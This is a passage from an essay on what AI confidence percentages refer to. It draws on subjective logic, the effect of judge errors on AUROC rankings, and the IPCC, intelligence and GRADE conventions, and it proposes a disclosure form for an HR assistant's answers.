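Nobody has tested Sharma and Shah's proposal, and they describe their figures as illustrations. It also divides confidence by the source of the doubt rather than by target. They define confidence as how strongly the evidence supports "a proposed plan, action, or result", which are three different targets. They do not specify what outcome would show that a context score of 0.88 was too high. An auditor who received the list would have eight targets to ask about instead of one.

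The approach of Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, does attach every number to a claim. An assurance argument is a structured case that a system has some property, such as safety, with a main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They express confidence in each claim using *subjective logic*, which divides it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against, and the usual setting for a true-or-false claim,

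belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Splitting confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty distinguishes a well-established percentage from a poorly established one. The assistant answered nine of twelve parental-leave questions from part-time staff correctly, which gives a belief of 0.64, a disbelief of 0.21 and an uncertainty of 0.14. It answered 880 of 1,000 leave questions correctly overall, which gives a belief of 0.88, a disbelief of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.002. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. To get a single probability, we add a share of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. A claim with no evidence then gets 50%, as does a claim with 500 pieces of evidence on each side, although we know much more about the second.

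Subjective logic also has different rules for combining different kinds of claim. If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the rule is a form of multiplication. If several sources bear on one claim, *fusion* pools their evidence. Two independent tests with nine correct answers out of twelve would together reduce the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.08. If the two tests used the same twelve questions, another version of fusion would leave the uncertainty at 0.14. The employee's 0.78 comes from a third rule, *deduction*, which calculates confidence in a conclusion from confidence in a premise and how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true or false.

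Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with one small safety argument and made-up inputs. When they assumed complete belief in every piece of evidence, belief in the main claim came to 0.86 instead of 1, because they had given each link in the argument an uncertainty of 0.05. With weaker evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. They did not compare these numbers with how often such claims turn out to be true, so the example shows only how the arithmetic works. They concede that the multiplication rule and the main fusion rule assume independent evidence, which often isn't the case, for instance when several measurements come from the same data. Someone also has to supply two conditional judgments for every link, which is a lot of work in a large argument.

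*Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues, offers a way to describe confidence scores instead of combining them. It covers systems that act on confidence, for example by searching again or passing a question to a larger model. It uses "confidence" for any score about reliability that affects such a decision, whether or not the score is a probability, and classifies each score in three ways. The *source* is where the score comes from, such as the model itself, repeated samples, a separate checker or outside evidence. The *unit* is what the score is attached to, such as a token, an answer, a step or a whole episode. The *role* is what the system uses the score for, such as selecting an answer, allocating computation or deciding when to stop.

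How a confidence score is used can reverse its meaning. Some developers prefer to train a model on examples where its confidence is low, because it has the most to learn from them. In a reply to a user, the same low confidence would be a reason to doubt the answer.

An auditor who knew a score's source, unit and role would know much more than one who had only "95%", but might still not know its target. Suppose two separate checkers each score the assistant's answer, and the company uses each score to decide whether to show the answer. The source, unit and role are the same for both, yet one checker may estimate whether the document supports the answer and the other whether the answer is true. The three-part scheme would need a fourth entry for the event that the score is about.

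Li and colleagues come close to this point in their closing discussion, where they observe that many useful signals "do not estimate the same underlying quantity". They leave open how to tell whether two signals are rival estimates of one property or measure different things. They also find no general rule for deriving confidence in an episode from confidence in its steps, and they complain that systems which merge several signals rarely record where each came from. They advise testing a confidence score by the decision it controls, since a score that works well for declining questions may work badly for choosing between models. The company's review threshold would fail such a test if the test counted wrong answers.

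The scheme is a classification, so no single experiment could confirm it. Many of the methods it classifies have been tested separately in experiments, but Li and colleagues do not test whether their three labels help anyone interpret a score.

### Errors in the marking

Even when everyone agrees on the target, a person or a program still has to judge the outcomes. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers from a major collection of language-processing research that evaluated confidence or uncertainty in generated text. In 61 of them, an automated judge decided which answers were correct. The judge was usually another language model or a program that measured overlap with a reference answer. Only 14 of the 61 papers checked the judge's decisions against human judgments.

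Ilia and Aziz then measured how much the choice of judge affects the ranking of confidence methods. Four small open models answered 300 short factual questions, people and automated judges marked the answers, and the researchers ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC under each set of marks. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the method that ranked first under human marking had an average rank of 6.3 under the worst group of judges, while the method that ranked last had an average rank of 1.3. Better judges distorted the ranking much less, but they could still make a good method look weaker. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human marking and about 0.81 under the best group of judges.

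The best methods generally lost the most, which random judging errors could explain. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and a judge mislabels a random 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones. A perfect method's AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.90, while a weak method's falls only from 0.60 to 0.58 because it is already close to the 0.50 expected from random ranking. Random errors therefore make methods look more alike without changing their expected order.

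The judge's errors can change the order only if they are related to the confidences. Ilia and Aziz cite Santilli and others, who found that answer length influences both judges and confidence methods. A judge that requires an exact match tends to reject longer answers, and the probability of a string also falls with its length. A method based on that probability will then score higher for predicting the judge's mistakes. In effect, its target has changed from whether the answer is correct to whether this judge will accept it.

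Part of the pattern in the rankings is built in, since a method ranked first can only move down and one ranked last can only move up. The samples were also small, at 100 answers per combination of model and question set. But the falls in AUROC do not depend on the rankings in the same way, and they are often large. Ilia and Aziz advise researchers to have people mark a small sample and then check whether the judge's marks put the confidence methods in the same order as the human marks. Checking only the judge's accuracy is not enough, because judges with similar accuracy produced quite different rankings.

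How a researcher calculates the score can matter as much as the marking. Kim and Kang found that the choice of prompt can reverse a comparison between two signals, and so can the treatment of ties. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values when it classified a set of short texts, and that more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%.

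Tied confidences cause trouble for a common test in which a researcher discards the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of those that remain. If 60 of 100 answers are marked 95% and the researcher wants to keep the best 30, the confidences give no basis for choosing among the 60. The researcher can fill the resulting gap in the plot with a straight line or a step, and this choice alone moved one method, agreement among samples, from best to worst. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the step as fairer. They also break ties by using token probabilities to weight the digits a model could have written, so that a model likely to write either "95" or "75" gets a number in between. With the step, this gave the best results of the methods they compared, 2.3 points above ordinary verbalized confidence, with no extra computation.

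## Stating the target in disclosures

The vendor and the auditor would not have disagreed about the workplace assistant if the vendor had written "95% supported by the document". Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have had similar trouble with the word "confidence" for decades, and each group now has written rules for what the word refers to.

### Two scales for climate findings

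The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has one scale for how sure its authors are of a finding and another for how probable an outcome is. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), its Fourth Assessment Report used "confidence" to refer to the correctness of the underlying data, models or analyses, and "likelihood" to refer to the uncertainty of specific outcomes. But one working group used both scales, another mostly used likelihood, and a third used neither.

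Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tried to clarify the distinction between confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on the evidence and how far it agrees, and readers should not interpret it as a probability. Likelihood has seven terms with percentages attached, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%). Authors usually report one or the other. They should give an outcome a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state the confidence. Either way, the chapter must include a "traceable account" of the evidence behind the finding.

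The IPCC would call a chatbot's stated confidence of 95% a likelihood, because it is a probability. A developer who used the IPCC's terms without explaining them would confuse most readers.

For findings that depend on other findings, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest evaluating the cause and the effect separately, since authors may be very sure what would follow from an event without being sure the event will happen. The parental-leave answer has this structure. The assistant has a 0.80 chance of having the right document and, if it does, a 0.95 chance of being right.

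IPCC reports have not always kept the confidence and likelihood scales separate. Katharine Mach, who helped write the guidance, and others analysed the Fifth Assessment Report in 2017 and found that author teams had interpreted the relationship between the two in different ways, often without explaining how.

### Separate sentences for intelligence

US intelligence agencies have a stricter rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They may not put the two in the same sentence. Under this rule, an analyst might tell the employee, "You are likely to get sixteen weeks. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not established that the policy is in force."

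The directive also attaches percentages to words, but its percentages differ from the IPCC's. "Likely" means 55 to 80% to an intelligence analyst and 66 to 100% to a climate scientist. An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" on the ODNI scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A chatbot that says "likely" without a percentage could mean either of these ranges or a different one.

A National Intelligence University research paper (NIU, 2024) describes how the distinction worked in practice. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, but dropped the experiment. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them, and the agencies then disagreed about the criteria. Senior officials were confused when the reports they read gave a likelihood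 and a confidence level in one sentence. One analyst complained that the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

The 2015 rule was supposed to fix this, but according to NIU, the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Most reports also seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, since the paper relies on complaints, readers' questions and repeated revisions of the guidance, and its information ends in April 2019. It shows that some experienced readers and writers mixed up the two scales, but not how many did or whether the separate sentences helped.

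NIU's explanation is that the same factors matter for both scales. It calls it "nonsensical" to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then claim low confidence in that judgment. This is usually right, because weak evidence should not make anyone nearly certain. (There are exceptions. You can be nearly certain that a stranger did not win last week's lottery while knowing nothing about her.)

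The overlap would cause a problem for the employee too. Suppose the assistant tells her that sixteen weeks has a 78% chance of being correct, and adds that it has low confidence because the policy may be out of date. The 78% already allows for an out-of-date policy, and would otherwise be 95%, but she can't tell that and may reasonably lower it again. Putting the two statements in separate sentences doesn't prevent this, because she still needs to know which doubts the percentage includes.

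### What medical certainty is about

Medicine had a single scale for certainty but no agreement on what the certainty referred to. The GRADE Working Group, which maintains a widely used system for rating medical evidence, had defined certainty as confidence that an estimate of a treatment's effect is correct, or good enough to support a decision. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that this definition was ambiguous. They defined certainty instead as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range.

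They give the example of a treatment that reduces strokes by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.0. If the treatment is cheap and safe, a reduction of 0.5 points might be enough to recommend it. The whole interval is above 0.5, so certainty is high. If the treatment also causes some heart attacks, doctors might want a reduction of at least 1 point. Part of the interval is below 1, so certainty is only moderate, even though the evidence about strokes is the same.

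If we treat the interval as a normal curve for the true effect and ignore other doubts about the studies, there is about a 99% chance that the reduction is above 0.5 points and about an 80% chance that it is above 1 point. The probability that it is exactly 1.3 points is zero, so certainty "in the estimate" can't literally mean certainty in that exact value.

Hultcrantz and colleagues ask reviewers to specify the threshold or range they are rating. They admit that this is hard when a treatment has several benefits and harms, because nearly everyone may be unable to consider all the thresholds at once. But *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, a later guide for medical reviewers, still defines certainty as the level of confidence that an estimate "represents the true effect", without specifying a threshold or range.

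GRADE's solution is the closest of the three to what a chatbot should state with its confidence, because it specifies the event that the probability refers to. "Sixteen weeks" can be wrong by a day or by a month. If the employee only needs to know whether she will be home until her child is three months old, the relevant target is "at least thirteen weeks", and its probability may be higher than 0.78.

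### Proposals for AI systems

For researchers, Kim and Kang offer the most detailed proposal, a checklist for papers that compare a model's written confidence with its token probabilities. They ask researchers to report:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answer;
- that the token probability and the judgment of correctness both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full text that came before the answer when they read its token probability, and where the answer began;
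- how they combined the probabilities of several tokens;
- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the format of the answers;
- a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, as well as calibration error;
- how they calculated the calibration error, and the margins of error for the comparison;
- the source and exact wording of any answer that they supplied for the model to rate.

Of these items, the text before the answer matters most, since it can reverse which signal looks better. The marking rule can also matter a lot. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, the difference in calibration error between the two signals changed by an average of 0.181 if they had read the token probabilities after the bare question. The change was only 0.005 if they had read them under the prompt that produced the answers. Switching to another formula for calibration error never changed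 the difference by more than 0.027 on average. A shorter form could leave out the formula, but it should keep the marking rule.

The list includes whose answer was scored because a researcher who has a reference answer can easily compute the token probability of that answer instead of the model's own. Under the original prompt, this substitution lowered the average token probability by 0.458.

Kim and Kang also found that a correction for overconfidence fitted under one prompt did not work under another. A developer who rewrites an assistant's instructions therefore has to recheck the assistant's confidence, even if the model is the same.

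The checklist covers how to measure confidence that an answer is correct. It was not designed to distinguish that confidence from support or from confidence in a whole task. Nobody has tested whether papers that follow the checklist reach more consistent conclusions.

Warren and colleagues found in interviews that chatbot users interpreted the same percentage in several ways. Their suggestions include telling users what a score represents, such as the likelihood that the answer is correct or its faithfulness to a source, and how the system calculates it, for example from agreement among sources or the quality of the search. Only the first explanation gives the user the target. "This rating reflects the quality of our sources" describes a signal, so a user who reads it still has to guess whether 85% is the chance that the answer is true.

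They also suggest marking the uncertain part of a reply, an idea from an interviewee who wanted the doubtful parts in bold with a request to check them. This would help with a reply that makes ten claims, since a single percentage can't show which claim is in doubt. But the evidence on highlighting is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which highlighting made replies easier to check, and another, by Jessica Bo and others, in which it made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In Villavicencio's experiment, highlighted words made people agree with the model more often.

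Warren's experiment did not test an explanation of the score. Some of its confidence labels came with the words "Learn more", but participants saw only a screenshot and could not click on them.

Warren and colleagues add that conservative confidence indicators may be preferable, because confident mistakes damaged trust the most. If "conservative" means deliberately too low, a conservative indicator seems a poor substitute for stating the target. For the assistant's reply, 85% would be wrong whether it measured correctness or support.

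Apple's interface guidelines give similar but more general advice, telling designers to know what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. This is sensible, but a designer could know that a value of 0.9 means success nine times in ten without having asked what counts as success. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews the guidelines of Microsoft, Google and Apple alongside formal standards. Its own transparency principle requires systems to communicate their limitations, such as when a prediction is uncertain or relies on incomplete data. A designer could arguably satisfy this with the words "low confidence", without stating what the confidence refers to.

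### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates what providers of "high-risk" systems must disclose about accuracy. Under Article 13, providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 also requires the instructions to declare the accuracy and metrics, and requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

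Neither article mentions the confidence of a single output. A provider's declared accuracy is measured over many cases, so it is evidence about the system's competence. If the workplace assistant were a high-risk system, its provider could declare 88% accuracy on leave questions while the assistant displayed "95% confident" under every reply.

A lawyer might argue that Article 13 covers the displayed percentage anyway, since the percentage is part of the output and nobody can interpret it without knowing what it refers to. This is a reasonable reading of a general duty, but no court has tested it because the duty does not apply yet. Even if the argument succeeded, the explanation would go to the employer, as the deployer, and the employee might never see it.

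The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for some products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

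An assistant that only answers questions about leave is probably not high-risk, but one that decides whether to grant leave might be, because the high-risk list includes decisions that affect the terms of someone's employment.

### A short disclosure form

The useful parts of these rules and proposals fit into six entries:

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Target | What event or proposition is the percentage the probability of? |
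| Success criterion | Who or what decides whether it came true, and by what rule? |
| Information used | What did the system take into account, and what did it leave out? |
| Signal | What quantity did the developer turn into the percentage, and how? |
| Validation data and date | On which cases did someone compare the percentage with outcomes, and when? |
| Known failures | In what circumstances is the percentage likely to be wrong? |

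The target entry follows GRADE's request that reviewers specify what they are certain of. Kim and Kang's checklist supplies most of the detail for the success criterion and the signal. The information entry should state which doubts the percentage already includes, because the two intelligence scales make it easy to count the same doubt twice. The date matters because a new prompt, model or set of documents can make an old test irrelevant. Known failures correspond to the circumstances that Article 13 requires providers to describe.

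A developer can test a completed form by giving it to a stranger along with a hundred replies. The target and criterion are clear enough if the stranger can mark each reply as a success or failure without asking what the developer meant. The criterion "the document contains the number of weeks in the answer" would pass this test, but "the answer is good" would not.

### Rewriting "95% confident"

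Suppose that the assistant's developers have checked 1,000 replies like the employee's, all of them marked 95%. As before, the documents supported 950 of the answers, and 780 of the answers were correct. For the employee, "Sixteen weeks. 95% confident" could become:

"There is a 78% chance that you get sixteen weeks. The main doubt is whether this policy is still in force, which the personnel office can tell you."

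The percentage now refers to what she wants to know. The rest of the sentence gives her the most useful check, since 180 of the 220 wrong answers came from a wrong document and only 40 from misreading the right one. It also leaves out a second number, which she could mistake for the first.

An auditor needs both percentages and a full entry for each:

| Entry | Answer confidence, 78% | Support, 95% |
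|---|---|---|
| Target | The employee is entitled to the leave stated in the answer | The answer follows from the document found |
| Success criterion | The personnel office's ruling under the policy in force on the day of the reply; omitting unpaid leave does not count as a mistake | Two people compare the answer with the document, and a third settles disagreements |
| Information used | The question, the document and the answer; not the list of policies in force | The document and the answer |
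| Signal | The support score, replaced by the share of past answers with that score that were correct | The score from a grounding check |
| Validation data and date | 1,000 replies about parental leave, June 2026; 780 correct (margin of error 2.6 points) | The same replies; 950 supported (margin of error 1.4 points) |
| Known failures | Gives the same 78% for current and out-of-date policies; unreliable for adoption from abroad | Does not detect out-of-date policies |

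The form shows a weakness that is missing from the sentence for the employee. The 78% is calibrated, but every reply in the sample gets the same figure, whether it is right or wrong. An auditor who read the entry for information could suggest checking each document against the list of policies in force. The assistant could then state about 95% for a current policy, and should search again if the policy is outdated.

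The filing needs a separate disclosure that defines success as a valid request in the personnel system. The assistant should make this disclosure before it files anything, while the employee can still stop the filing. At that point, the chance of a proper filing is about 70%.

If the developers have only tested support, they have no basis for the 78%. They could instead write, "The policy we found says sixteen weeks, but we have not checked that it is still in force." This is more useful to her than the original reply, even though it contains no percentage.

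### Would anyone read it?

An obvious objection is that most people would ignore a six-part form under every reply. Warren's interviewees wanted sources but admitted they would skip them when in a hurry. The form might instead make people trust the answer more, as longer explanations did in Steyvers's experiments.

This is a good argument for giving users a single plain sentence and keeping the form for auditors. The IPCC similarly states its confidence in a word or two in the summary and puts the traceable account in the chapter. Warren and colleagues also suggest richer displays for high-stakes questions and minimal ones for everyday questions. An answer about how often to water a plant, for example, probably doesn't need a percentage.

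Users can still misread a sentence that states the target. Many people misread rain probabilities despite their official definition. The intelligence agencies made rules to keep their scales separate, but their readers stayed confused. Critics could reasonably conclude that explaining the target to users is a waste of effort.

But neither case is quite like the proposed sentence. The phrase "a 30% chance of rain" didn't include its definition. Readers of the intelligence reports had to keep two scales apart, whereas the employee sees one percentage for the event she cares about. "A 78% chance that you get sixteen weeks" plausibly leaves less room for misunderstanding than "95% confident", but this hasn't been tested. Auditors are a simpler case, because they can't mark the replies at all without a target.

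### The cost of checking each target

Every target needs its own outcomes, and some take longer to collect than others. To estimate a success rate near 78% to within 5 points, a developer needs about 264 marked replies. If comparing an answer with its document takes two minutes and establishing what an employee is really entitled to takes fifteen, testing support takes about 9 hours and testing correctness about 66. The developer has to repeat at least part of this work after each significant change to the system. A small company may reasonably decide that it only has time to test support.

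A developer can honestly report support if it labels the figure as support. Of the five kinds of confidence, it needs to validate only those that the system displays or acts on. Testing a second target adds little time if the developer uses the same replies for both. Someone who has spent fifteen minutes working out an employee's entitlement needs only two more to compare the answer with the document, so testing both targets takes about 75 hours in total. If the developer also records whether each document was the right one, it can use the same sample to count how many mistakes come from the search and how many from the reading.

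Fewer replies are enough for a rough check after a change. Fifty would give a margin of error of about 11 points, small enough to detect a large drop but not a slight one.

### Targets without labels

Sometimes nobody can feasibly determine the outcome. A company can list its policies in force, but no such list exists for the whole web, and experts may disagree about whether a medical article is right. A developer required to state the probability that a source is true might make up a number.

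The form should allow "not assessed" as an entry. Under IPCC guidance, authors who know too little about a variable should describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning any confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. For the same reason, a chatbot with no information about a source should not assign it 50% confidence.

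A disclosure can still report facts that bear on the question. ODNI asks analysts to describe the age of their information, its completeness and the possible bias of its source. An employee can check a statement such as "This policy is dated March 2024, and we found no later version", and the developer can write it without marked examples.

The remaining option is to state the confidence conditionally: "If this policy is still in force, there is a 95% chance that you get sixteen weeks." This is accurate, and a developer can test it using only documents known to be current. But the employee may remember the 95% and forget the condition. When a wrong answer would have serious consequences, it is probably safer to give her the condition without the number.

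Vendors have a commercial reason not to state what their confidence figures refer to. A vendor that replaces "95% confident" with "78% likely to be correct" will look worse than a competitor that keeps the 95%, even if their products are identical. Buyers can remove that disadvantage by asking every vendor to report confidence in the same target, judged by the same success criterion on the same questions.
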